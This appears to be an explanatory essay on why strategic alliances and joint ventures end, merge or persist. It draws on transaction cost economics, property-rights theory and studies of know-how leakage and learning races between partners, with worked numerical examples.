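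Tadelis and Williamson use a simple game to show how haggling can waste money. Two firms dispute 10 units of profit, and without lawyers an arbitrator would give each firm 5. A firm that hires a lawyer gets 7.5 if the other has none, but if both hire lawyers, each gets 5. As long as a lawyer costs less than 2.5, each firm does better by hiring one, whatever the other does. If a lawyer costs 2, both firms hire one and each ends up with 3, so together they spend 4 of the 10 units without changing how the profit is divided.

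Tadelis and Williamson give Boeing's 787 Dreamliner as a real example of a failure to coordinate. Boeing outsourced work on a larger scale than it ever had, and in late 2007 it had serious delays because its suppliers were preoccupied with their own problems. Tadelis and Williamson report that the problem eased after Boeing bought the fuselage supplier in 2009. The case shows how a disturbance can lead to integration, but it is only one case, and Boeing might have solved the problem in other ways.

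In the cost example, disturbances can be represented as an extra cost for the hybrid. With that cost added, the zone where the hybrid is cheapest shrinks from both ends.

| Extra cost to the hybrid | Values of k for which it is cheapest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 to 4 |
| 0.8 | 1.87 to 3.2 |
| 1.6 | Only a tie, at k = 2.4 |
| More than 1.6 | None |

With an extra cost of 1.6, an alliance at k = 2 costs 8.6, while a market costs 8, so the partners would do better to separate. An alliance at k = 3 costs 10.1, while a hierarchy costs 9.5, so one partner should buy the other out. The same disturbances could therefore lead to either dissolution or a buyout, depending on how specialised the investments are.

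This result depends on differences in how much disturbances add to each form's cost. If a disturbance adds 1.6 to all three costs, the hybrid zone does not change. Disturbances can explain why partners abandon hybrids for both alternatives only if they add more to the cost of hybrids than to the cost of either markets or hierarchies.

The formal model in Tadelis and Williamson's chapter suggests that more frequent disturbances may hurt markets too, by making hierarchy the better choice for a wider range of transactions. The model compares only markets and hierarchies. It measures asset specificity as k, the chance, from 0 to 1, that the buyer cannot replace the supplier after a disturbance. The buyer pays the cost of adapting, A, only if there is a disturbance and the supplier cannot be replaced, so if q is the chance of a disturbance, the expected cost is q × k × A. In the chapter's numerical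 example, the market is better as long as q × k is less than 0.5. Firms therefore switch to hierarchy at k = 0.83 if q is 0.6, and at k = 0.56 if q is 0.9.

The three-form example changes in a similar way if the cost of disturbances grows with k. Suppose disturbances raise the market's cost to 2 + 4k and the hybrid's to 4 + 2k, but leave the hierarchy's unchanged. The hybrid zone then runs from k = 1 to k = 2.67, which is narrower than before and lower on the scale. Some firms that used to buy on the market would now form alliances, and some existing alliances would end in buyouts. On these assumptions, disturbances push alliances toward integration but not toward the market.

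### Foreseeable disturbances

In *“Disturbances” in Transaction Cost Economics*, the organisation scholar Nicolai Foss (2007) finds Williamson's 1991 discussion of disturbances sketchy and puzzling. He objects especially to the claim that firms abandon hybrids when disturbances become more frequent. If partners can anticipate disturbances, he argues, their frequency should not matter. A power plant needs more coal every winter, for example, but its contract can specify larger deliveries from November to March. One unexpected disturbance could do more harm than many that the partners had planned for.

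The objection is a good one, but a clause for a foreseen event works only if the partners can also verify the event and enforce the clause. In his 1985 book, Williamson gives the example of a contract that requires a larger delivery in one set of circumstances than in another. The partners have foreseen both, but if an outsider cannot easily tell which has occurred, the buyer can falsely claim that the larger delivery is due.

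In *Are Joint Venture Partners More Opportunistic in a More Volatile Environment* (2007), Yadong Luo studied 188 foreign joint ventures in an emerging economy. Luo expected opportunism to increase when industry structure was unstable, information was hard to verify, or laws were hard to enforce. The abstract, which Foss reproduces, reports that opportunism increased with the last two but gives no such result for industry instability.

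The effects were stronger in ventures that depended more on the host country. They were weaker in fast-growing industries, possibly because partners in a growing business have more to lose from a quarrel. Luo also found that volatility affected performance partly through opportunism.

These findings fit the view that disturbances do the most harm when partners cannot prove what happened or enforce what they agreed. But Foss points out that Luo's measures of information and law have no clear theoretical link to disturbances. A country can have weak courts for decades without anything unexpected happening. The study also covers only joint ventures, so it can't show whether volatility hurts them more than it hurts markets or hierarchies. It found a rise in opportunism, which doesn't establish that more ventures ended. Foss wrote in 2007 that there was virtually no empirical work on how disturbances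 affect the stability of hybrids, and Luo's study only partly filled that gap.

### Why a narrow zone is not enough

A narrow zone explains why firms would form few hybrids, but not why those hybrids would end. Suppose the hybrid is cheapest only between k = 1.87 and k = 3.2, and that conditions never change. Firms with a transaction at k = 2.5 would form an alliance and keep it, while firms with a transaction at k = 3.5 would choose a hierarchy from the start. Neither group would have a reason to switch unless they had made a mistake.

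Williamson recognised early on that the theory depends on change. In 1971 he remarked that transaction costs are "uninteresting under fully stationary conditions", as quoted in the Knowledge Problem blog post *More on Ostrom and Williamson, and Decentralized Coordination*. The choice between a market and a firm becomes interesting only when the parties have to adapt in ways they did not plan.

If conditions change, an alliance with a narrower zone tends to reach an edge much sooner. Suppose k rises or falls by 0.33 each year, with equal probability, and an alliance starts in the middle of its zone. In the original zone, from 1.33 to 4, each edge is four steps away. The average time to reach an edge in such a random walk is the square of the number of steps, or 16 years. If disturbances add 0.8 to the hybrid's cost, the zone is half as wide, so each edge is two steps away and the average time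 falls to 4 years.

In practice k may tend to rise. Tadelis and Williamson note that asset specificity can develop without deliberate investment, as people from two firms pick up knowledge and skills by working together. If an alliance began at k = 3 and k rose by 0.2 a year, it would reach k = 4 after five years, when a buyout would cost no more than the alliance. This is probably the theory's best argument for drift, because the cooperation itself makes integration more attractive. The rise in foreign takeovers among older Portuguese ventures would fit this argument, but Mata and Portugal did not measure asset specificity.

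Other changes work in the opposite direction. According to Williamson, uncertainty usually falls as an industry matures, and firms can then rely more on outside suppliers, although they may delay the change if their assets are long-lived. In the example, if the extra cost of disturbances fell from 0.8 to zero, an alliance at k = 3.5 would become cheaper than a hierarchy. The theory therefore predicts movement in both directions, and some alliances may last for decades because their conditions stay within the zone.

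The model also leaves out the cost of switching. Partners who end an alliance have to value its assets, move its staff and perhaps pay lawyers. If switching costs the equivalent of 1 unit a year, an alliance at k = 4.5 would continue, because moving to a hierarchy would reduce costs by only 0.5, from 10.75 to 10.25. Ending the alliance would become worthwhile only after k reached 5. An alliance could therefore look stable for years after another form had become slightly cheaper.

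### Opposed forces inside an alliance

In the cost model, change is mostly something that happens to the partners. Das and Teng (2000), in *Instabilities of Strategic Alliances*, look for its source in tensions within the alliance. They describe three pairs of opposed forces: cooperation and competition, rigidity and flexibility, and a long-term and a short-term orientation. An alliance needs some of each force. For example, two carmakers that develop an engine together must share their designs but protect the rest of their technology, because they still compete for customers.

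Das and Teng argue that an alliance becomes unstable when one side of a pair gets too strong. Strong cooperation, rigid structures and long-term plans make the partners resemble a single firm, and the alliance may end in a merger. If the carmakers move all their engineers into one laboratory and plan every future engine together, they may have little reason to stay separate. If competition, flexibility and short-term aims dominate, the partners behave more like traders on a market and the alliance may dissolve. For instance, each carmaker might keep its best engineers out of the joint work and insist on the right to leave at a month's notice.

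In this account, unlike in the cost model, the balance can shift even if technology, laws and demand stay the same. The account also predicts which ending is more likely. But this prediction is hard to test, because a researcher who knows that an alliance merged could easily find signs of strong cooperation in its history, and one who knows that it dissolved could find signs of competition. A fair test would have to measure the forces while the alliance was still running and then wait to see how it ended.

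### Renegotiation

Partners can also renegotiate an arrangement that no longer suits them. Jeffrey Reuer and Africa Ariño surveyed Spanish firms to find out when this happens. They sent questionnaires to the people most directly involved in 189 alliances and received 91 replies, 80 of them complete enough to use. About 45% of the alliances in the sample involved shared equity, and 84% were with foreign partners. Partners had renegotiated the contract in one-fifth of these 80 alliances.

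Reuer and Ariño tested whether partners renegotiate when the form of their alliance does not suit the transaction. They estimated the probability p that each alliance would use equity, based on its asset specificity, the number of other available partners, any earlier alliances between the same firms, whether it crossed a border, and the size of the firm. If p was 0.3, the misfit was 1 − 0.3, or 0.7, for partners who had chosen equity, and 0.3 for partners who had chosen a contract without equity.

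Partners were more likely to renegotiate when the misfit was larger and when they had made more specialised investments. A large misfit gives them a reason to change the contract, and specialised investments make the alliance worth fixing. Renegotiation was also more likely if a change in the firm's strategy had substantially affected the alliance. It was less likely if the contract contained strong safeguards, such as rights to audit the partner's records or provisions for arbitration and lawsuits.

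Changes in the alliance's environment had no clear effect, which fits poorly with the idea that outside disturbances unsettle hybrids. Reuer and Ariño suggest that alliances exposed to such changes tended to have stronger contractual safeguards. If so, the result supports Foss's point that partners can prepare for disturbances they expect.

The evidence is thin, however. The main analysis used seven explanatory variables and covered 71 alliances, of which only about 14 had been renegotiated and about seven had experienced a change of strategy. The measure of misfit is also valid only if firms with similar alliances usually choose efficiently. If most firms choose badly, a firm that chose well would get a high misfit score.

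The survey also did not compare renegotiation with termination, so it shows which alliances had changed their contracts but not which ones would otherwise have ended. Some partners may have renegotiated and then separated a year later. Even so, the study casts doubt on the assumption that competition quickly eliminates unsuitable forms. Some firms had unsuitable arrangements, and some of them changed the terms while staying in a hybrid. A change in costs therefore does not have to lead to a market or a hierarchy, contrary to the destination claim.

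### Delegation at Oticon

A firm might try to get the benefits of a hybrid without a partner by giving its employees or divisions the freedom of independent businesses. The owner would step in only when coordination was worth the trouble, which Williamson calls selective intervention. If this worked perfectly, a large firm could do everything that several small firms do, and sometimes more. Hierarchy would never cost more than a market or a hybrid, and one firm could run the whole economy.

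Tadelis and Williamson argue that it cannot work perfectly because it depends on promises that nobody can enforce. Suppose the plant's owner buys the mine and wants its managers to work as hard as they did when it was independent. The arrangement requires four promises:

- The owner lets the managers keep the mine's profits, whatever happens.
- The managers take good care of machines that they no longer own.
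- The owner intervenes only when the plant and the mine will gain overall.
- The owner reports the gains honestly and divides them as agreed.

The owner controls the accounts, so he can shift profits from the mine to the plant by changing the internal price of coal. The managers can neglect the machines, and the damage may not show for years. Both sides can foresee this, so the managers have less reason to work hard and the owner has more reason to supervise them.

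In a 2003 paper on what he calls "internal hybrids", Foss examined this problem at Oticon, a Danish maker of hearing aids. In the early 1990s the company replaced much of its hierarchy with a loose structure known as the "spaghetti organization". Employees were largely free to start projects and choose which ones to join, but managers kept the authority to overrule them and often used it. Foss argues that these interventions damaged employees' motivation because teams could not count on being allowed to finish what they had started. About a decade later, Oticon had returned to a more conventional structure.

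Foss's explanation is that the managers could not credibly promise to stay out of decisions they had delegated. Each intervention may have seemed sensible at the time, for example if a project was running over budget. But employees deciding how much effort to put into a new project would consider the chance that a manager would cancel it. A written rule against intervening would not have helped much, because the people who wrote it could change it.

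Oticon is a single case, and other problems may have contributed to the retreat, such as the difficulty of coordinating many projects at once. Courts also generally leave disputes inside a firm to its managers, so Oticon's employees had little recourse if a manager stopped their project. But a partner in a joint venture has a contract and usually seats on the board. These make it harder for the other partner to take back a decision, but they also mean that both partners have to agree before anything can change.

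## How does fear of losing assets or know-how affect an alliance?

Partners often insist on shared control because each fears what the other would do without it. One fear is hold-up, which the power plant and the coal mine risked once the boilers were in place. The other is appropriation, in which one partner takes more of the value or know-how the other brought to the alliance than they agreed.

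Suppose the mine's owner has a secret method for washing coal. If the plant's owner threatens to stop buying, the mine's owner loses money until they settle. If the plant's engineers copy the method, the mine's owner may win damages in court but can't make the engineers forget it. A change of ownership can therefore solve hold-up, but it helps much less with know-how that has already leaked.

### Who controls the asset when the contract is silent

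Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and later Hart and John Moore (1990), built the property-rights theory of the firm around hold-up. The owner decides whatever the contract leaves open, so ownership affects what each side could earn if the two fell out. That in turn affects how they divide the gains when they cooperate, and a party that expects a small share will invest less.

Here is an example with invented numbers for the washing company. Suppose either owner can spend 60 on training its own engineers, and the training adds 100 to profits if the owners work together. No contract can specify how good the training must be, so the owners bargain over the 100 after one has paid for it. Assume that the owner who paid gets whatever it could earn from the training without the other owner, plus half of what remains of the 100.

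If both partners own the company and each has a veto, neither can run the washing line alone. An owner that spends 60 on training therefore gets back only 0 + ½ × 100 = 50, so neither owner trains anyone, although each training programme would have produced a net gain of 40.

Now suppose the plant's owner has sole control and could earn 80 from its training without the mine's help. It gets 80 + ½ × 20 = 90, so the training is worth paying for. The mine's owner would still get only 50 from its own investment, so it doesn't invest. In general, if an investment adds V and the investor could secure a share λ of it alone, the investor receives ½(1 + λ)V. When each partner can veto the other, λ is zero for both. Hart and Moore concluded that, on assumptions like these, joint ownership is never the best arrangement, because giving one partner control strengthens its incentive without weakening the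 other's.

The result changes if the partners invest in equipment instead of their own people. Suppose each can spend 40 on better machines for the line, which again add 100. The machines stay with whoever controls the line. If the plant's owner has sole control, it could earn 80 on its own from machines that the mine's owner paid for, so the two would split only the remaining 20 and the mine's owner would get 10. Under joint ownership neither side can use the machines alone, so they split the full 100 and an investor gets 50, which is more than the 40 it spent.

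| Investment | Joint ownership with vetoes | Sole control by the plant's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Training its own engineers, at a cost of 60 | Neither invests | Only the plant's owner invests |
| Better machines, at a cost of 40 | Both invest | Only the plant's owner invests |

A veto can therefore discourage investment or protect it. The theory predicts a buyout if a venture needs shared equipment early on and later mostly needs one partner's skilled staff. But it doesn't imply that ventures usually develop that way, and some may need new equipment for as long as they exist.

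Real joint ventures contain such vetoes. Sampson, in *The Cost of Misaligned Governance in R&D Alliances*, quotes an agreement between SICPA Industries and Flex Products under which a committee with equal numbers of members from each firm could assign work only by unanimous vote. Other clauses make the veto less of an obstacle than it is in the model. When Parlex Corporation and Shanghai Radio Factory set up a joint venture to make flexible printed circuits, they left daily decisions to a general manager paid by the venture.

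### Why know-how is hard to price and to protect

A buyer can't judge what a secret is worth without seeing it, but has less reason to pay after seeing it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. An alliance avoids part of it, because partners can share the profits from know-how instead of agreeing on a price in advance. But the partners then have to work together, which exposes the know-how.

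Oxley and Sampson (2004), in *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances*, list five things that a firm can pick up from a research partner:

- hints about the partner's strategy, or about which technical ideas are feasible
- figures for comparing its own performance with the partner's
- the names of key employees it might hire away
- written knowledge, such as formulas and designs
- unwritten skills and routines

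They argue that partners can hardly avoid leaking the first three in any research alliance. A contract can restrict the use of formulas and designs, and partners can protect their unwritten skills by dividing the research into parts and working separately. Protecting those skills becomes much harder once the partners also manufacture or sell together, because each side's staff then have to see how the other works.

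Companies in an alliance can worry about losing specific skills. In the joint venture between General Motors and Toyota, Toyota was keen to protect its skills in designing small cars and managing suppliers, while General Motors wanted to protect its skill in managing American dealerships, according to *Learning and Protection of Proprietary Assets in Strategic Alliances* (Kale, Singh and Perlmutter, 2000).

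### Do firms choose safer forms?

An equity joint venture should reduce the risk of appropriation because each partner has money at stake, sits on the board and can see more of what the other is doing. *Appropriability Hazards and Governance in Strategic Alliances* (Oxley, 1997) ranked types of alliance from the most market-like to the most firm-like and reported strong support for this kind of prediction. According to Oxley and Sampson's summary of the earlier results, firms were more likely to use equity when an alliance covered more technologies or activities, or had more than two partners.

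The same pattern has another explanation. *The architecture of cooperation* (Gulati and Singh, 1998) drew attention to the difficulty of coordinating tasks that depend on each other across two firms. If two companies both design and manufacture a chip together, each sees more of the other's methods, but they also have more schedules and specifications to reconcile. Both concerns would lead them toward a joint board, so a link between broad alliances and equity is not by itself evidence of fear.

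Oxley and Sampson asked whether partners who have more to fear also attempt less together. They studied 208 research alliances that began in 1996 and involved at least one maker of electronics or telecommunications equipment. In 63% of them, the partners did only research and development together, and in the rest they also manufactured or marketed together. One-fifth were equity joint ventures. The table shows how the partners differed. A "leader" is a firm on the magazine *Red Herring*'s 1997 list of the top 100 technology companies.

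| Joint activities | Alliances | Partners in the same industry | No leader among the partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 131 | 15% | 53% |
| Research and manufacturing | 19 | 26% | 74% |
| Research and marketing | 37 | 0% | 62% |
| All three | 21 | 14% | 81% |

None of the 37 alliances that combined only research and marketing were between firms in the same industry. Firms without a leading position were more willing to do everything together, possibly because they had less to lose and wanted to catch up.

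The estimated effects are fairly large. The coefficients imply that two firms from different countries and industries, neither of them a leader, have about a 60% chance of going beyond research when they work together on a modest improvement to existing technology. The chance falls to about 38% if both have their headquarters in the same country, which Oxley and Sampson use as a rough sign that they compete. It falls to about 40% if the firms come from different countries but the same industry. However, the industry effect is only weakly significant and is based on just 28 same-industry alliances.

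Firms also had reasons other than fear to limit a project. Partners with similar patents were more likely to manufacture together, even though one might expect them to compete for the same engineers. Oxley and Sampson infer that firms whose expertise is too different cannot absorb enough of each other's knowledge to run a factory jointly.

The results on equity were mixed. For a typical cross-border alliance between firms in different industries, adding manufacturing or marketing raises the estimated chance of a joint venture from about 11% to about 29%. This fits the idea that firms want more protection when they share more. But partners from the same industry were less likely to choose equity than other partners with the same range of activities, although Oxley and Sampson had expected competitors to want more protection. In the example, the chance would fall from 29% to about 4%.

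Oxley and Sampson think antitrust law is unlikely to be the main reason for this, though it could explain some of it, since regulators might object to competitors selling their products together. American laws of 1984 and 1993 eased the treatment of joint research and production, they note. They add that regulators examine equity joint ventures more closely than contracts, so antitrust should affect whether partners use equity more than which activities they share.

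Neither point fully answers the objection. The laws they describe cover research and production but not marketing, the activity that competitors avoided. When they estimated the two choices separately, they found clearer evidence that same-industry partners avoided equity than that these partners narrowed their activities, but neither result was statistically significant in the main joint estimate. Fear of leakage and fear of regulators may both have influenced these choices.

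### Starting in a safer form or moving to one

These tests concern the form partners choose at the start of an alliance. A firm that sees a high risk of appropriation can insist on equity, limit the project or refuse to ally at all. None of these choices involves ending an existing alliance. They may even hide the effect of fear on survival, because the partners with the most to fear are the most likely to have taken precautions.

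Fear of losing assets or know-how can make partners more likely to end an existing alliance only if the risk grows after they have chosen its form, or if they misjudged the risk at the start. The risk might grow, for example, when a partner enters the other's main market or a project advances from research to production. The partners could then switch to a safer form, for example by replacing a contract with an equity joint venture.

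Sampson's results suggest that switching from a contract to a joint venture for protection could reduce an alliance's gains. She studied 464 research alliances in the telecommunications equipment industry and measured the new technology they produced. Alliances whose form suited the transaction, according to transaction cost theory, gained on average 138% more than those whose form did not. Too much bureaucracy did more damage than too little protection, and she concludes that a contract is more efficient than a joint venture in all but the most extreme cases. A frightened partner that insists on a joint board may therefore lose more through slow decisions than through leaks. But Sampson compared different alliances, so her figures do not measure what happens when a single alliance switches.

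### Ventures between competitors

Partners that compete in the same market should have the most to fear, since each can use what it learns against the other. Park and Russo's *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation* provides the most direct evidence that rivalry shortens a venture's life, but only for electronics, an industry in which know-how is unusually valuable.

The failure rate of these ventures rises to a peak in their middle years. This fits a fear that a partner will take assets or know-how, since partners reveal little at first and more as the work goes on. It could equally reflect the time it takes to discover that a product will not sell. The rate may fall later only because the most fragile ventures have already closed.

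In *The effect of national culture, organizational complementarity, and economic motivation* (1997), Park and Gerardo Ungson studied 186 joint ventures and found that those between American and Japanese firms lasted longer than those between two American firms. If companies from the same country are closer competitors, as Oxley and Sampson assume, fear of appropriation could explain the difference. But Hennart and Zeng found that mixed-nationality ventures ended sooner, so nationality does not seem to be a reliable substitute for measuring competition directly.

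Competition can also hold a venture together. *Direct Competition, Number of Partners and the Longevity of Stakes* (Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal, 2006) surveyed Spanish firms about joint ventures reported in the press between 1986 and 1992. By February 2002, 54 of the 82 firms had left their venture. In 24 cases the partners had dissolved the venture, in 25 the firm had sold its stake to a partner or an outsider, and in 5 it had bought the remaining stakes.

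Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal found that firms kept their stakes longer when a venture had more partners, but only if all the partners were competitors. Otherwise, each additional partner made an exit more likely. Their explanation is that competitors often form ventures to reach a scale that none could reach alone, or to agree on a technical standard. For instance, six small manufacturers might share a plant that each would find very hard to build alone. Partners from different industries gain less from adding members but still have to reconcile more interests.

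They also argue that joint marketing should help competitors stay together. Six manufacturers that sell separately each have a reason to contribute less to the shared plant, because improving it also helps their rivals, whereas selling together lets them share the profits from whatever they contribute. Oxley and Sampson found that competitors tended to avoid joint marketing, but this is compatible with the Spanish result, since the few that do agree to it may be those that trust each other most. The Spanish evidence is limited because only 99 of 609 questionnaires came back, and some asked about ventures that had started more than fifteen years earlier.

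### Stakes, limits and trust

Partners can also reduce these fears without ending the alliance. One way is to make a credible commitment through mutual stakes. If each partner puts 10 million into a joint venture, a partner that cheats risks its own money. Partners can also limit what they share. When the chip company Ramtron worked with Fujitsu, each company managed the work at its own site. In Ramtron's alliance with ULVAC, each company kept the rights to technology it had already developed, and they shared the rights to anything either invented during the alliance.

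Kale, Singh and Perlmutter tested a third possibility, that people who know and trust each other are less likely to steal. They call the trust, respect and friendship between individuals in the two firms "relational capital". They argue that it helps a firm learn from its partner and also protects the firm's own secrets, because colleagues who value the relationship will respect an agreement about what is off limits. They sent questionnaires to 592 American companies and received 212 complete replies, each about one alliance. On scales from 1 to 7, managers rated the relationship, how conflicts were handled, how much their firm learned and how well its core know-how was protected.

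A one-point increase in relational capital was associated with about a third of a point more protection, after accounting for conflict management, the fit between the partners, earlier alliances, age, nationality and equity. Handling conflicts jointly was also positively but more weakly associated with protection. Managers who reported more learning tended to report better protection (a correlation of 0.39). This correlation should have been negative if every gain in openness reduced security.

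Equity had no significant association with protection, but mutual stakes may still reduce the risk of leaks. Firms may choose equity for the alliances where they most fear leaks. If equity then lowered that risk to an ordinary level, managers would report about the same protection with or without it.

The evidence for trust has similar problems. The same manager normally rated both the relationship and the protection of know-how, so a generally favourable view of the alliance could have raised both scores. Trust may also result from good behaviour rather than cause it, since managers will trust a partner that has not stolen anything. A manager may not know about a leak, particularly if the partner's staff seem friendly. Kale and colleagues acknowledge that the close contact needed to resolve conflicts may let secrets out. Their survey makes it plausible that partners can learn from each other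 without losing their secrets, but it did not test whether trusting partners stay together longer.

### Buyout or withdrawal

The risk of hold-up gives a partner a reason to buy out the other. If the plant's owner fears that the mine's owner will block the washing line, it can remove that veto by buying the other half of the company. According to the property-rights argument, the partner whose future investments matter most should become the owner. A sale can leave both partners better off, because the buyer can make investments it would not have made under joint ownership and pay the seller part of the gain.

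A partner that fears losing assets or know-how more often has a reason to leave than to buy the other partner out. Closing a joint laboratory stops further leaks, although it can't recover what the other side has already learned. A buyout is less useful because the other partner's engineers would take their knowledge home. It makes more sense when most of the valuable know-how is in the venture's own machines, records and staff, and the buyer no longer needs the other partner's help. Park and Russo found that rivalry raised the failure rate, which is consistent with withdrawal, but they measured competition, not the partners' fears.

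A worried partner can also narrow the alliance. The mine's owner might move the secret washing step back to the mine and use the joint company only for the rest of the process. The owners would share less but would still be in a hybrid, so fear need not lead to a market or a hierarchy. Oxley and Sampson found signs of such limits at the start of alliances, but their data do not show how often partners add them later.

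## Do partners race to learn from each other and then leave?

Some firms enter an alliance to learn. A foreign manufacturer that doesn't know how to sell in a country might partner with a local distributor, planning to sell there itself once it has learned how. If the distributor is also trying to learn how to make the product, the two are in a learning race, in which each partner tries to absorb the other's skills first and so stop needing it. Unwanted leakage mainly makes firms cautious about what they share, but a learning race would eventually end the alliance, because working together would gradually remove the partners' reason for doing so.

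### Who learns more

Hamel (1991), in *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances*, studied nine international alliances in detail and found that partners were not equally good at learning. He explained the differences by three characteristics of a firm:

- Intent: whether the firm joined the alliance to acquire its partner's skills or only to use them.
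- Transparency: how easily the partner can observe and understand the firm's own skills.
- Receptivity: how willing and able the firm's staff are to learn.

For example, a carmaker that wants to learn might rotate its engineers through a joint factory and have them teach their colleagues when they return. If its partner sends only a few managers, who never return to the main company, it will learn much less from the same factory.

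Hamel concluded that how partners work together may affect learning more than the alliance's structure does. He also argued that longevity may be a poor measure of success. If the manufacturer learns to sell within two years and leaves, it has gotten what it wanted from the alliance, even though a survival study would record an early termination.

A study of nine alliances can show how one partner can learn faster than another, but the sample is too small to estimate how often this happens or how often the faster learner then leaves.

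### Private and common benefits

*The dynamics of learning alliances* (Khanna, Gulati and Nohria, 1998) explains the race by separating private benefits from common benefits. As *Common and Private Goals in Learning Alliances* (Kapmeier, 2005) summarizes the distinction, a firm earns private benefits by applying what it learned from its partner to business unrelated to the alliance, while common benefits come from applying what both firms learned to business related to the alliance. If the manufacturer and the distributor sell kitchen appliances together, the profits on the appliances are common benefits. If the manufacturer uses what it learns about local shops to sell its own power tools, the profit on the tools is a private benefit.

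A firm that has finished learning gets no further private benefit from the alliance but still has to pay for its part of the joint work. Suppose the alliance costs the manufacturer 5 a year in staff and equipment. Its share of the appliance profits is 3 a year, and each year of learning is worth 4 to its other business. The manufacturer gains 2 a year while it is learning and loses 2 a year afterwards. It then has reason to stop contributing, even if the distributor is still learning and wants to continue.

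How much a firm can gain privately depends on its relative scope, which is roughly the share of its markets that the alliance covers. If the manufacturer sells twenty products and the alliance covers one, it could apply what it learns from the distributor to the other nineteen. A distributor that handles only two products could apply what it learns to just one other. Khanna and colleagues expect firms with a high ratio of private to common benefits to behave most competitively, and here that would probably be the manufacturer.

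A firm may also leave because it can now do the alliance's work alone. Suppose two firms, A and B, each earn 10 a year from their alliance. A needs two years to learn B's skill, and B needs four to learn A's. A firm with both skills can earn 14 a year alone, so A does better by leaving after year two. If the alliance paid each firm 16 a year, A would stay, even though it could do the work without B.

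The table shows what each firm would earn over six years. It assumes that B can earn 5 a year alone if A leaves before B has finished learning, and that the firms don't take each other's customers.

| What happens | A earns | B earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaves after year two | 76 | 40 | 116 |
| Both stay until B has learned, then separate | 68 | 68 | 136 |
| The alliance pays each firm 16 a year and both stay | 96 | 96 | 192 |

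A gains 8 and B loses 28 when A leaves early. But the alliance ends in both of the first two cases, so a difference in learning speed affects when it ends and who gains. Whether it ends at all depends on how much the partners can earn together compared with apart.

Partners can influence this comparison when they decide what the alliance will cover. Khanna (1998) argues in *The Scope of Alliances* that this choice affects the mix of private and common benefits, and therefore the alliance's stability. For instance, if the manufacturer and the distributor added power tools to their joint business, the profits on the tools would become a common benefit. But a broader alliance also exposes more of each firm's know-how.

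### New terms instead of an exit

A partner that has finished learning can also stay and ask for a larger share. Inkpen and Beamish (1997), in *Knowledge, bargaining power, and the instability of international joint ventures*, argue that such ventures become unstable when bargaining power shifts between the partners. A partner's power depends on how much the other needs it, so a distributor loses power as its manufacturing partner learns to sell. Inkpen and Beamish define instability as a major change in the partners' relationship that is unplanned and premature for at least one of them. A buyout both partners had planned would not count, but a forced renegotiation might.

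*Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2020) has a more recent model that can show how this shift would affect A and B. The partners bargain as they did over the washing company, each getting what it could earn alone plus half of the extra they earn together. Suppose that after two years A has learned B's skill and stops teaching B. A could then earn 14 a year alone and B only 5, a total of 19, while together they earn 20. A therefore gets 14 + ½ × 1 = 14.5 a year, and B gets 5.5. The alliance continues, but B's income has fallen by almost half.

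If B could earn 7 alone, the firms would earn 21 apart and only 20 together, so they would separate. Learning ends an alliance when it lets the partners earn more apart than together. It can also end an alliance when the partners can't agree on new terms. In one version of the model, only one partner knows how much it could earn alone. The other partner sometimes offers it too little, and the alliance breaks up even though both could have gained by continuing.

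Arora and colleagues also note that some benefits of learning give a firm no reason to leave. The manufacturer, for example, may be able to profit from its power tools whether or not the appliance alliance continues. The chance to use a skill elsewhere may even make the alliance more attractive. Only "rival" benefits, which a firm gets by leaving, strengthen its position in this kind of bargaining.

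### Would a likely loser take part?

Inkpen (2000), in *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances*, objected that the framework of Khanna and colleagues relies on simple economic models, which he thought left it "somewhat disconnected from the process of alliance management". In practice, learning rarely finishes on a particular date. The distributor's methods keep changing while the manufacturer studies them, so if the manufacturer leaves after two years, its knowledge may soon be out of date.

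According to Arora and colleagues, Inkpen went further in 2002 and called the idea of a race "largely unrealistic", because it is unclear why a firm that expects to lose would join. Such a firm may still join if it would earn more than by staying out, as B does in the example. If B never joins, it earns 5 a year, or 30 over six years. If it joins and A later forces new terms on it, B earns 10 a year for two years and 5.5 a year for four, or 42 in total.

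The objection is stronger if A's new skill would let it damage B. Suppose that if they separated, A would take so many of B's customers that B would lose 4 a year. By the same bargaining rule, A could demand 19 of the joint 20, leaving B with 1. B would then earn only 24 over six years, so it would do better to stay out. A firm therefore has most reason to avoid the races that would hurt it most if it lost, provided it sees the danger in advance.

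### What both lose by withholding

A firm that fears losing the race can join the alliance but teach its partner as little as possible. *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* (Larsson et al., 1998) classifies a firm's strategy by how receptive it is to its partner's knowledge and how open it is with its own.

| Strategy | Receptive to the partner's knowledge | Open with its own |
|---|---|---|
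| Collaboration | Highly | Highly |
| Competition | Highly | No |
| Compromise | Moderately | Moderately |
| Accommodation | No | Highly |
| Avoidance | No | No |

A partner that shares its knowledge openly can be exploited, but if firms protect themselves by withholding, the alliance produces less knowledge for them to share. Suppose each firm gains 8 if both are open and 4 if both withhold. If only one withholds, it gains 10 and the open firm gains 2. Each firm then does better by withholding, whatever the other does, so both end up with 4 instead of 8.

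Larsson and colleagues expect trust, earlier dealings between the partners and a long-term outlook to help firms avoid this result. They found partial support for their framework in earlier case studies and surveys. Much of that research measured only the partners' receptiveness or only their openness, so it could not fully test how the two firms' strategies interact.

Kapmeier used a computer simulation to show how withholding can spread. Two firms aimed to produce 30 patents together, and one also wanted knowledge for an unrelated business. Once it had that knowledge, its scientists became less open, the other firm's scientists became less open in response, and managers withdrew staff. If the private aim was ten patents, this happened too late to stop the firms from reaching their joint goal. If it was only two, the firm finished its private learning early, and its partner began withdrawing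 scientists at about week 17 of the simulation, 12 weeks after the alliance started. Without private aims, the firms reached the joint goal around week 30.

The simulation depends on its assumptions, especially that scientists quickly notice when their colleagues become less open, but it suggests that a small private aim can do more harm than a large one. Kapmeier also cites a real alliance between an American and an Indian firm. The Indian firm withdrew a considerable part of its resources, the American firm then withdrew a similar amount, and the alliance ended soon afterwards. The case shows withdrawal spreading from one partner to the other, but it doesn't show that learning caused the first withdrawal.

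Partners may also withhold knowledge for years without separating. Nypro, a plastics company, worked with Vistakon, a division of Johnson & Johnson, on moulds for disposable contact lenses. Nypro's senior managers opposed integrating the two engineering teams more closely because Vistakon could use Nypro's trade secrets to develop other technologies or bargain for lower prices. The project continued with less sharing. Members of SEMATECH, a research consortium of semiconductor manufacturers, were reluctant to share sensitive production methods, so the consortium changed its research programme and carried on.

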